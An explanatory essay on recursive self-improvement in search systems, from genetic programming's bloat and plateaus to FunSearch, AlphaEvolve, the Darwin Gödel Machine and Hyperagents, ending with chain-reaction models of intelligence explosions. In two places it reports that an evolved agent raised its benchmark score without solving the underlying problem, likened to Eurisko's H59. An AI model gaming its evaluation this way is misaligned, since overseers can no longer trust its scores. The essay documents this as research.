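Koza concluded that genetic programming could take advantage of faster hardware, but the table shows that a new kind of result usually needed about ten times the computing power. The Pentium cluster produced no more results than the Parsytec machine, which was 68 times slower, although the cluster had harder problems and less time. This is what we would expect from a system that improves its designs but not itself. The group also improved its software during these years, so some of the progress in the table came from people rather than faster computers.

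### What levelled off

In 2010 Koza predicted that genetic programming would produce more results, and more impressive ones. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, a run that took 80 hours would take 48 minutes after ten years and less than a minute after twenty.

Computers did get much faster. In *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, Langdon (2022) reported that one 16-core computer processed the equivalent of 1.1 trillion program instructions per second in his fastest run, and about 0.65 trillion in a typical one. Koza's 1,000 processors together ran at about 0.35 trillion clock cycles per second. The comparison favours the newer computer, because Langdon's software skips repeated work and his programs did not need a circuit simulator.

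Koza's list ends in 2010, and standard genetic programming does not seem to have made another advance as large as the one from reinventing old patents to producing new inventions. Its designs also stayed small. Orlov and Sipper wrote in *Evolutionary Software Improvement for Instruction Set Meta-evolution* that evolution could find only relatively small solutions and could not produce a whole piece of software. In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016) used a test problem from a collection based on introductory programming textbooks, in which a program had to print a text with every space replaced by a line break and count the other characters. The best earlier systems had solved it in only about half of their runs.

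The word "plateau" needs some qualification. Koza's group had produced nearly all the patent results, so the end of those results may partly reflect what one group chose to work on. Evolutionary methods also kept winning prizes, with 42 Humies winners from 2004 to 2013. And researchers still use genetic programming for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. *Generalized Fixed-Depth Prefix and Postfix Symbolic Regression Grammars* (2024), for example, describes a version that has 2,000 formulas per generation and uses mutation 80 percent of the time and crossover 20 percent, almost the reverse of the usual rates.

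### Programs that grow without improving

Bloat is growth in the size of evolved programs without matching gains in fitness. William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, studied it by letting runs continue long after they had solved their problem.

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved programs to solve a problem with six true-or-false inputs. Two of the inputs select one of the other four, and the program has to return the selected input's value. There are 64 combinations of inputs, so the highest score is 64. Each generation had 500 programs built from four logical operations. He used crossover but no mutation, and stopped a run when a program reached a million nodes.

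In a typical run, all 500 programs had a perfect score by generation 312, but they kept growing. One program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected its output, and one from generation 500 had 16,831, of which 141 did. By generation 4,000, some programs had more than 300,000 instructions, and still only a few hundred affected the output.

Most of the rest was harmless because of expressions that always return the same value. For example, "x and not x" is always false, so "(x and not x) and B" is false whatever B is. B can be a subtree of 10,000 nodes, and crossover can replace any of them without changing the program's output.

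Programs with a lot of useless code have an advantage under crossover. A random crossover point has a 0.8 percent chance of hitting working code in the program with 16,831 instructions, but a 50 percent chance in a program with the same 141 working instructions and 141 useless ones. The larger program's children are therefore much more likely to keep the perfect score. In Langdon's typical run, 90 percent of the children that lost the perfect score had inherited most of their code from a parent of below-average size. Selection removed these children, so the average size rose.

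Langdon also worked out where this process should stop. If c of a program's n instructions do useful work, crossover damages about c/n of the children. A population of P programs therefore produces about P × c/n damaged children per generation, which is less than one when n is larger than P × c. For 500 programs with an average of 497 working instructions, the limit is about 250,000 instructions. Above that size, selection has almost no damaged children to remove, and the average size drifts up and down at random. In ten runs of up to 100,000 generations, with 50 programs and no size limit, the largest programs reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. By the end of each run, the average size was at most 6 percent of that run's maximum.

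Bloat uses up memory and time, but researchers can prevent it by limiting the size of programs. The symbolic regression system from 2024 keeps every formula at a fixed depth, and *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which compares language models with standard mutation, limits its trees to four levels. Bloat therefore cannot explain the plateau by itself. It matters more as evidence that selection favours programs whose behaviour changes little under crossover, which also makes them hard to improve.

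### A million generations

Bacteria in a laboratory experiment led by the biologist Richard Lenski were still evolving beneficial mutations after more than 70,000 generations. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, tested whether evolving programs would also keep improving. The programs had to match the formula x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² and were scored by their average error at 48 values of x. They could use the four arithmetic operations, x and 250 constants. Langdon and Banzhaf again used only crossover, and they varied the population size because smaller populations left more memory for each program.

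| Programs per generation | Runs | Generations reached | Runs within 0.01 of the target at all 48 points | New best programs per run | Largest program in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | Under 10,000 | 9 | 389 to 3,583 | 15 million nodes |
| 500 | 6 | 24,000 to 112,000 | 3 | 664 to 5,852 | 400 million nodes |
| 48 | 11 | 143,000 to 1 million | 0 | 3 to 2,921 | 397 million nodes |

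Improvement continued for thousands of generations in most runs with the two larger populations, so genetic programming does not always come to a complete stop. But the steps became smaller and smaller. The target is the square of x³ − x, so an exact solution needs only 15 nodes:

```
(* (- (* x (* x x)) x)
   (- (* x (* x x)) x))
```

Most of the runs produced ever closer approximations to the target, millions of nodes long. Only one had an average error as small as a billionth. Thousands of late improvements can therefore mean that a run is refining a clumsy design and has little chance of finding the simple one.

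Loss of diversity was part of the reason genetic programming levelled off. The programs in a population almost always had different code, but more and more of them had the same score. In one run with 500 programs, every program had the same score in 30 percent of the generations. A tournament between programs with equal scores picks a winner at random, so selection had no effect in those generations. When a better program appeared late in this run, its descendants took over the whole population in about six generations.

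Small populations could also get stuck on a bad answer. In one run of a million generations with 48 programs, the best program from generation 19 onwards returned about 0.077 whatever the value of x. Earlier programs had come close to the target at more points, but they died out because their average error was larger.

Lexicase selection, a different way of choosing parents, can help here. The computer puts the test cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then, of those, only the ones that do best on the second, and so on. A program that is unusually good at a few cases can become a parent even if its average is poor. Spector and colleagues wrote that lexicase selection maintains diversity significantly better than earlier methods and solves more of the textbook programming problems.

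### Changes that disappear on the way up

In a program tree, a change low down can affect the output only if it passes through every operation above it, and each operation can erase it. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 8, so a program that continues from the sum gives the same answer either way.

To measure how often this happens, Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved ten programs to calculate the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. He let the runs continue for 1,000 generations to get very large programs, from 771 to 131,159 nodes. Some were still slightly wrong. He then replaced the value at each node with a random number, one node at a time, in each of 20 test cases. The ten programs had 487,186 nodes in total, so he made about 9.7 million replacements. In 99.7 percent of them, the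 program's output stayed the same.

The replacements that mattered were mostly within a few levels of the top of the tree. The chance that a change survived fell about a hundredfold for every 14 to 23 operations it had to pass through. A change of 1 disappeared about as often as a replacement with a random number, so the size of the change made little difference. Many changes vanished in a multiplication by zero. Most of the others stopped at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers, because it returned its default value both before and after the change.

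The smallest evolved program was also the most sensitive to changes, with about 7.5 percent of its nodes able to affect the output. Selection had favoured resistance to change for 1,000 generations, which might have made the evolved programs unusually resistant, but Langdon (2022), in *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, found the same effect in random, unevolved formulas of 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Even with 1,501 test cases, changes deep in a formula seldom affected its score. Computers round their results, so a small change can disappear when the program adds the value to a much larger number.

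This partly explains why AM's changes to long definitions so rarely led anywhere. When scores don't differ, selection cannot favour a promising change over a useless one, and the search becomes a random walk. Adding tests helps only slowly. Langdon argued that the combined power of independent, equally good tests grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 tests to 1,000 would only triple it.

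Changes near the top of a tree have the opposite problem, because they can alter the whole program at once. *Structured mutation inspired by evolutionary theory enriches population performance and diversity* (2023) describes a system that predicts how strongly each type of change will affect the finished program, then makes mild changes often and drastic ones rarely.

Langdon thinks that evolution cannot produce large, deep structures, and that large evolved systems will have to consist of many shallow programs, each close to its inputs and outputs. He has sketched a system of 1,300 such programs but has not shown that it would keep improving.

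Langdon's newest long runs suggest that the representation matters. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs to predict a chaotic series. Each program was a list of instructions acting on a few stored numbers. Over 100,000 generations, the programs grew to 4 million instructions. Almost none of the instructions lost information, and they mostly moved it from one stored number to another. The runs typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages, although long, successful programs again resisted most changes.

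### Expensive tests and forgotten solutions

Simulators took up most of the computing time for most of the results on Koza's list, yet each simulation yields very little information. Langdon points out that selection ultimately needs only one bit from a test, whether the program gets to have a child, and that bit is noisy because tournaments involve chance.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test less. Some systems stop testing when it is clear which program will win a tournament, or run only some of the test cases. Langdon's software starts at the point where a child differs from its parent and works up the tree. If it reaches a node where the child's values match the parent's in every test, it stops, because their scores must be the same. In the Fibonacci runs, it evaluated only 2.9 percent of the instructions by generation 1,000.

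This saves so much work because most children behave exactly like their parents, which is also why the search makes so little progress. It would not help much with circuits, because a new component can change the voltages throughout a circuit, and the simulator then has to calculate them again. In a tree, a node affects only the nodes above it.

Genetic programming also discards most of what a run spends computation to find. When Koza's group worked on the six recently patented circuits, nothing that evolved in the first run could shorten the sixth. Sripramong's library of small circuits gives a rough idea of how much reuse could save, but a person assembled it.

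To avoid starting from nothing, Orlov and Sipper evolved one part of an existing program. They did this with their own genetic programming system, refining its instruction set for a particular class of problems. This is a level 3 improvement, but people still chose which part to evolve and provided the rest.

### Evolving the operators

Crossover and mutation are programs themselves, so genetic programming could in principle evolve them too. In his 1987 diploma thesis, five years before Koza's first book, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, proposed evolving programs that modify other programs, then programs that modify those, and so on. He called this "the meta-meta-meta...-hook" in the thesis's subtitle.

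*Meta-Genetic Programming* (Edmonds, 2001) described a working system with two populations, the usual one of candidate solutions and one of operators, written as trees, that produce the next generation of solutions. More populations can be added on top, and a population of operators can even act on itself. Edmonds found that the language for writing operators has to preserve variety among the solutions. An operator that always returned a copy of its first input, for example, would soon leave nothing to select from.

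Adding levels makes the testing problem worse. An operator has no score of its own, so the computer has to judge it by the children it produces. If it takes 20 children to judge one operator fairly, and 20 operators to judge one program that makes operators, then judging that program takes 400 children. The next level up would take 8,000. Evolving operators is faster than the ordinary method only if the better operators save more tests than it took to find them.

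### Programs that make their own children

Lee Spector avoided separate populations by having each program contain its own method of reproduction, which he called autoconstructive evolution. In *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution*, Spector (2010) argued that people knew little about the best way to produce offspring in genetic programming, and that nature's methods of reproduction had themselves evolved.

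The approach depends on Push, a programming language that Spector designed partly for this purpose. A Push program keeps each type of data, such as numbers or text, on a separate stack. Code is also a type of data, so a program can both solve a problem and assemble a child's code. An instruction that lacks the data it needs does nothing, so any combination of instructions will run.

Spector's first such system was Pushpop, which he and Alan Robinson described in 2002. It could solve only simple problems, like finding the formula 5x² + x − 2 from examples. AutoDoG, the 2016 system, makes each child as follows:

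1. The computer picks two parents by lexicase selection.
2. It runs the program of one parent, with the code of both parents available as data. The program can copy, delete, duplicate or randomly replace pieces of this code, and the result is the child.
3. It tests whether the child can produce varied offspring. The child makes several temporary children with itself as its mate, and these must differ from the child and from one another. Some must also differ from the child by different amounts.
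4. If the child fails, a new random program takes its place. If that program fails too, an empty one does.

Spector and colleagues tried AutoDoG on the exercise with spaces and line breaks. It solved the problem in 5 to 10 percent of runs, better than any earlier autoconstructive system had done on a hard problem. But ordinary genetic programming with human-designed operators had reached about 50 percent.

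Spector and colleagues also compared one successful run of each kind by counting the edits that separated a child from its parent. With the ordinary operators, the number settled early and stayed below about 200. It varied much more in the AutoDoG run, where half the children differed from their parents by fewer than 20 edits and some by nearly 2,500. The children also fell into distinct groups, and some families of programs grew or shrank steadily over many generations. They took this as evidence that the methods of reproduction were evolving, but called it anecdotal because it came from single runs.

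The history of the winning program makes it harder to credit the evolved methods with its success. Its family began in generation 91 with a random program, which the computer inserted, following a rule written by people, because another child had failed the test in step 3. Spector and colleagues did not know which of AutoDoG's features had made it more successful than its predecessors, and lexicase selection alone is known to help ordinary genetic programming.

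### Why the gains did not compound

AutoDoG has to discover a good way of making children while it is also solving the problem, so it starts far behind a system whose designers have already supplied one. To produce a recursive gain, it would have to catch up and then use its better methods to find still better ones. Spector and colleagues wrote that the earlier systems had never reached the threshold where this could begin, and they did not claim that AutoDoG had. Evolved methods would also have to carry over from one run to the next. An obvious test is to start a new problem with the reproduction code from a successful run, but they reported no such experiment.

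A deeper difficulty is that selection acts on a method of reproduction only through its immediate results. If a program's children are usually broken but occasionally much better, most of them are eliminated at once, and its method is lost with them. A program that makes near-copies of itself has descendants that survive even if they never improve. In the extreme case, a program in an autoconstructive system copies itself exactly, and if its score is fairly good, its copies quickly fill the population. Every system of this kind has therefore needed a rule against clones. Ordinary genetic programming has no self-copying programs, but bloat has a similar effect, since the largest trees in Langdon's runs had children that behaved almost exactly as they did.

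## Evolutionary search with language models

AM, Eurisko and genetic programming mostly changed code without any information about its purpose. If this was a main cause of their stalls, as Lenat and Brown thought in AM's case, a search should get further with edits informed by the code's purpose, even if the selection method stays the same.

Large language models made it possible to test this. They are neural networks trained to predict text, including huge amounts of human-written code, and can produce a plausible new version of a program on request. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Evolution through Large Models, a project led by Joel Lehman, as an early system that used them for mutation. The test does not separate the effect of sensible edits from that of subject knowledge, because a language model supplies both, and Lenat had also come to blame a lack of knowledge.

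### FunSearch and the comparison with random mutation

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied Google DeepMind's system FunSearch to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The problem is set in a grid where every point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, which is far too many to check every possible set.

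The researchers wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, that takes the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. Only the short function that calculates the priority evolved. At the start it gave every point the same priority. The search then repeated these steps:

1. The computer picks two versions of the function from one subpopulation, favouring high scores and short code.
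2. It puts them into a prompt, the worse one first, and the language model writes the next version.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. The score is the size of the cap set.
4. The computer stores the new version, unless it crashed, ran too long or gave an invalid result.

FunSearch periodically replaced the worse half of its subpopulations with copies of good functions from the others. The language model, Codey, stayed the same throughout. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large.

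The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes the most direct test of blind variation. The goal was to find a set of 3,003 vectors of a kind mathematicians use to build large cap sets. The team ran the search five times with each of two language models, and five times with random mutations that inserted, deleted or altered single operations.

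| Source of new versions | Runs that found all 3,003 vectors | Best result otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Codey | 2 of 5 | |
| StarCoder, an open-source model | 0 of 5 | Sets large enough to improve the known lower bound for cap sets |
| Random mutations | 0 of 5 | No more than 2,763 vectors |

With Codey, a full set took about two million programs. The random search ran past 50 million and plateaued. The team had adjusted the random mutations so that they could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and the team kept finding operations it had to add by hand. This is good evidence that blind variation was a real obstacle, although it comes from one problem and one set of mutations.

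Sensible edits were not enough without selection. When the team removed it, so that Codey always worked from the initial prompt, no run found the full set. The random mutations also did better than the team expected, and the team credited this to the skeleton and to selection.

FunSearch improved designs (level 1), while the model, the evaluator and the skeleton stayed fixed. People made the one improvement to the search itself. They read one of the evolved functions, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and restricted later searches to sets with that symmetry, which let them find much larger sets.

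### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved functions of at most 20 lines and needed millions of samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves files of several hundred lines and typically needs thousands of samples. It uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to make many proposals and a stronger one to make occasional better ones. The user supplies an evaluator and a working program, and marks the parts that may change. The models propose edits, which can affect several parts of the program at once.

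The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found its method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard numerical search and, over 15 mutations, changed the search's optimizer, starting values and measure of error.

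That is an improvement at level 2. AlphaEvolve worked similarly on more than 50 other mathematical problems. Each evolved program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Early programs in a run tended to make large gains and later ones fine adjustments, so progress evidently slowed as the run approached the limit of its problem.

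AlphaEvolve also had a language model write instructions for the prompts, and evolved those instructions in a separate database, much as meta-genetic programming evolved its operators. Results on the matrix problem were worse without this feature, so it was a modest gain at level 3.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, including those that train Gemini:

| Target | What changed | Result |
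|---|---|---|
| Data centre scheduling | The rule that ranks machines for each new job | Recovered 0.7 percent of the computing capacity of Google's whole fleet |
| A routine for training Gemini | How it splits large matrix multiplications | The routine ran 23 percent faster, and training took 1 percent less time |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs) | Removal of unnecessary bits | Engineers accepted the change, though later design tools also caught the problem |
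| A routine for running a model on graphics processors | Code that a compiler had already optimized | The routine ran 32 percent faster |

The second row is a recursive gain, because Gemini helped to speed up the training of its successors, which can in turn run AlphaEvolve. The gain was small, though. Judging from the two percentages, the routine took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that one round of feedback takes months. If each round took four months and saved another 1 percent, training would get about 3 percent faster a year, and every round would need a new inefficiency of similar size.

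A year later the company was using the system routinely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, lists a circuit design that went into the next generation of TPUs and rules for managing cached data that took two days to find instead of months. It also says that Klarna, a payments company, used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Like Koza's list, the report gives no count of failures. It also gives no new figure for how long a feedback round takes.

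People still define the problem, which can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

### How much the search adds

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether systems like AlphaEvolve need their many parts. They compared two baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first baseline asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best one. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random sample of the earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

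The independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with rounds did so on six. These are four of the results, with AlphaEvolve's for reference:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown, probably larger) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
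| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

On the last problem, every method ended at the same value, slightly better than the earlier record of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. The new formulation, which people had supplied, improved the result by about twenty times as much as the search had.

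Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published bound on circle packing in all three runs with its usual expert advice, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Some of what looks like efficient search therefore comes from knowledge the user put in the prompt.

These results seem to conflict with the FunSearch and AlphaEvolve papers, where switching off evolution clearly worsened results. The model may explain part of the difference, since Gemini 2.5 is newer than the models in either paper, and good proposals leave less for selection to do. The baseline with rounds also builds on earlier programs, even though it ignores their scores. AlphaEvolve's lead on the kissing number suggests that search still matters on hard problems, though its larger budget and better hints may account for some of that lead. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source system and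 reports that it beat ShinkaEvolve and a second rival on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

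It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files in order to solve programming tasks. Every new agent that can still edit code goes into an archive. In each step, the computer does the following:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, examines the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement to the agent.
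3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.

The search favours parents with high scores and few working children. With the published settings, an agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20 percent gets about 0.05. The program divides this weight by one plus the agent's number of working children, so after nine working children the better agent is about as likely to become a parent as the weaker agent with none. This keeps the search from concentrating on a single family, as some of Langdon's long runs did.

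Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 steps on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one feature switched off. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved by the best agent, on subsets of the two benchmarks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
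| Initial agent | 20 | 14 |
| Full system | 50 | 38 |
| The initial agent makes all the changes (no self-modification) | 39 | 28 |
| Each change starts from the latest working agent (no archive) | 23 | 14 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30 |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change handicapped all the later ones, and the system got almost nowhere.

In the third row, where the initial agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Roughly 60 percent of the gain therefore did not depend on improving the agent that made the changes, and the figure for Polyglot is similar. Self-modification added the rest, presumably because better coding agents also made better changes to themselves. Without self-modification, progress slowed quickly after the first steps. The full system kept improving for longer,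 but Zhang and colleagues left open whether it would have continued past 80 steps.

The full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. The added gain therefore comes from a comparison with the same number of steps but different spending, and it seems to rest on one run of each version. On the cheaper Polyglot benchmark, the team repeated the full system's run three times and got consistent scores, averaging 40.7 percent.

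Scores on small test sets also overstate the winner's ability. The best agent on Polyglot solved 38 percent of a 50-task subset but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, while the initial agent scored about 14 percent on both. Gideoni and colleagues found the same effect when systems searched for better ways of using a language model on mathematics problems. The winners scored lower when tested repeatedly, and on new problems they all did worse than a majority vote among several answers.

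The agents made sensible but familiar improvements. They learned to view part of a file, to replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Some of these improvements carried over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent, evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 percent. But the best Polyglot agent, which o3-mini had powered during testing, raised the two Claude models' scores by little more than one point each, perhaps because it mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

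The agents were both the designs (level 1) and the means of producing further designs, so the system improved some of its own machinery (level 3). The language models, the benchmarks, the method of choosing parents and the step that proposed improvements stayed fixed. In a side experiment, one agent raised its score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure, much as Eurisko's H59 had done.

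### Successors in 2026

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey, describes two systems that change different parts of this design. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while it works on a software task, without a separate evolutionary run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses parents. It rates each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Unlike Spector's self-reproducing programs, an agent can therefore earn a high rating through its descendants. This way of choosing parents is a level 3 improvement, but people designed it and the system cannot revise it.

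The most ambitious successor is the system described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026). The paper starts with an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, that an agent that gets better at the test tasks also gets better at changing itself. This is plausible when the tasks are programming, but learning to write better poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

A hyperagent is therefore a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including its own code. The hyperagent can change the step that proposes improvements, which was fixed in the earlier system. Because the meta agent can edit itself, the design does not need the tower of further levels used in meta-genetic programming.

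Zhang and colleagues tested the system on programming, predicting which research papers reviewers would accept, and designing rewards for training robots. On the Polyglot programming benchmark, its gains were about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although nobody had tailored it to programming. In the other two areas it did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems, and the gains held on tasks it had not seen. Versions without self-modification or without the archive made little or no progress.

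They also ran a test much like Eurisko's restart with its new heuristics. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper reviews and robot rewards and used them to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred hyperagents were still good at producing better agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, not the task agent. Gains from one area also added to further gains in another. Because the task was new, this is better evidence of a gain in the designer than Eurisko's restart, and the gain is at level 3.

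General working methods carried over, such as keeping a memory between steps and tracking the performance of earlier versions. The researchers had deliberately made the first hyperagent very simple, so some of the progress consisted of adding features an engineer would have included from the start. The language model, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results do not yet establish improvement that accelerates itself or continues without limit.

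## What the stalls suggest about recursive gains

Only some of these systems could change how they searched, and they slowed down for different reasons. The table compares AM, Eurisko and standard genetic programming with the recent searches that use language models.

| | AM | Eurisko | Standard genetic programming | Search with language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better designs (level 1) | Mathematical concepts up to prime factorization | Fleets, circuits, mathematical concepts | Filters, controllers, lenses | Cap sets, matrix multiplication, data centre scheduling |
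| Better rules (level 2) | None | Rules for designing ships, circuits and programs | None that the system itself could use | Evolved search programs |
| Better machinery (level 3) | None | New kinds of slot, rules against bad changes to rules | Subroutines, but only within one run | Evolved prompts, agents that edit their own code |
| What stayed fixed | Rules, operators, notation | Control loop, simulators, protected scoring code | Operators, building blocks, simulator | Language model, tests, usually the choice of parents |
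| People's part | 115 concepts, 243 rules, the meaning of the results | Notation, starting knowledge, daily weeding of rules | Building blocks, fitness measure, simulator | Problem, tests, starting program, the model itself |
| How it slowed | Fewer useful concepts as definitions grew, then no memory left | Each subject needed more hand-written knowledge, and Lenat moved on | Bloat, loss of variety, about ten times the computing power for each new kind of result | Smaller gains late in a run, but no long record yet |

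The last column combines several systems, and no single system did everything it lists. The column on genetic programming leaves out attempts to evolve the operators, in which AutoDoG did worse than human-designed operators.

In every column, people supplied the evaluator and no system improved it. Eurisko did change its circuit simulator once, by accident, and produced a flip-flop that worked only with a half twist.

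### The limit that a simulator sets

Lenat thought a program experimenting in a simulator could only restate the knowledge people had put into it. In a simulation of Newton's physics, it might reach Lagrange's equations, which describe the same motions in a different form, but not Einstein's theory.

A program that searches for physical laws in a Newtonian simulation cannot discover relativity, because its evaluator would count Einstein's correction as an error. According to Einstein, a clock moving at a tenth of the speed of light runs about half a percent slow, but in the simulation it keeps normal time. Better heuristics would only bring the program to the wrong law sooner, and a longer search would not correct it. Lenat considered connecting such a program to a human expert by teleprinter instead, but he thought this was never quite as good as having the subject matter inside the machine.

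The limit applies much less to designs than to facts about the world. The rules of a circuit simulator determine the behaviour of far more devices than its programmers thought about, so Eurisko could find the JMOS cross there, and Gibbons could then build it. A search can also find a simulator's mistakes, as happened with the 101-person crews in the wargame.

A fixed evaluator usually limits the score a self-improving system can reach, and a better searcher only reaches that limit sooner. Software avoids part of this problem because a program that tries to make code faster can run the code and time it directly, without a simulation. So does mathematics when a computer can check the answer exactly. No such test exists for "a more capable AI system". Researchers use benchmarks instead, and one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments raised its score without solving the underlying problem.

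### The chain-reaction model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, took a model of self-improvement from nuclear physics. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The number k is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes.

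If each improvement to a program leads to k more, the total follows the same formula as in the earlier example of rules that lead to further rules. When k is below 1, the total, counting the first improvement, is 1/(1 − k), which is 100 for k = 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

A small change in k near 1 therefore makes a large difference. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 when it first sustained a reaction. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, and he let it run for 28 minutes, enough for a 16,000-fold increase. At a k of 0.9994, one splitting would have led to about 1,700 in total before the reaction died out.

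Yudkowsky's example of a low k is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. In *Recursion Magic* (2008), he imagined running one on its own source code. Normally this gives a faster compiler that produces the same output, so a second pass gains nothing. But if the compiler had been running out of time before it could try every optimization, a version that was 20 percent faster could try more of them, and the next versions would be 24 percent and 24.8 percent faster than the original. Each gain is 0.2 times the one before, so k is 0.2 and the total gain levels off at 25 percent, which is 20 percent times 1/(1 − 0.2).

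Yudkowsky called the analogy between self-improvement and a nuclear reactor inexact. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, but a program can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be new. If the easy improvements come first, k, the average number of further improvements that each one leads to, falls as the process goes on.

Suppose each improvement leads to k more, and k starts at 1.6 and falls by 0.2 in each round. A single improvement would then lead to rounds of 1.6, 2.2, 2.7, 2.7, 2.2, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.1 before the process stopped, for a total of about 14 including the first. During the first three rounds it would have looked like a runaway process. If k falls by only 0.1 per round, the total is about 45, so the speed of the decline matters as much as the starting value.

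An improvement to an AI system can raise or lower k. In a reactor, k stays the same however many neutrons there are, because the neutrons do not add uranium.

The model also leaves out time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examined how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If each round takes a year and doubles a system's abilities, they grow exponentially but remain finite at every date. They can become infinite by a particular date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if the rounds take a year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years, so even a fixed gain per round would make the abilities infinite by then.

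Ord does not think anything real would reach infinity, and he expects the fastest phase to end when the rounds can't get any shorter. In Fermi's reactor, a round lasted roughly a tenth of a second, and a doubling took about 1,150 rounds. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training took months to feed back.

### Whether the early systems had a feedback loop

A commenter on *Recursion Magic* wrote that all insights "eventually bottom out in the same way that Eurisko bottomed out". A stronger version of this argument is that narrow optimizers will not improve themselves without limit, because the early ones stalled. This argument holds only if those systems had a real feedback loop, the loop itself caused the stall, and later optimizers have the same weakness.

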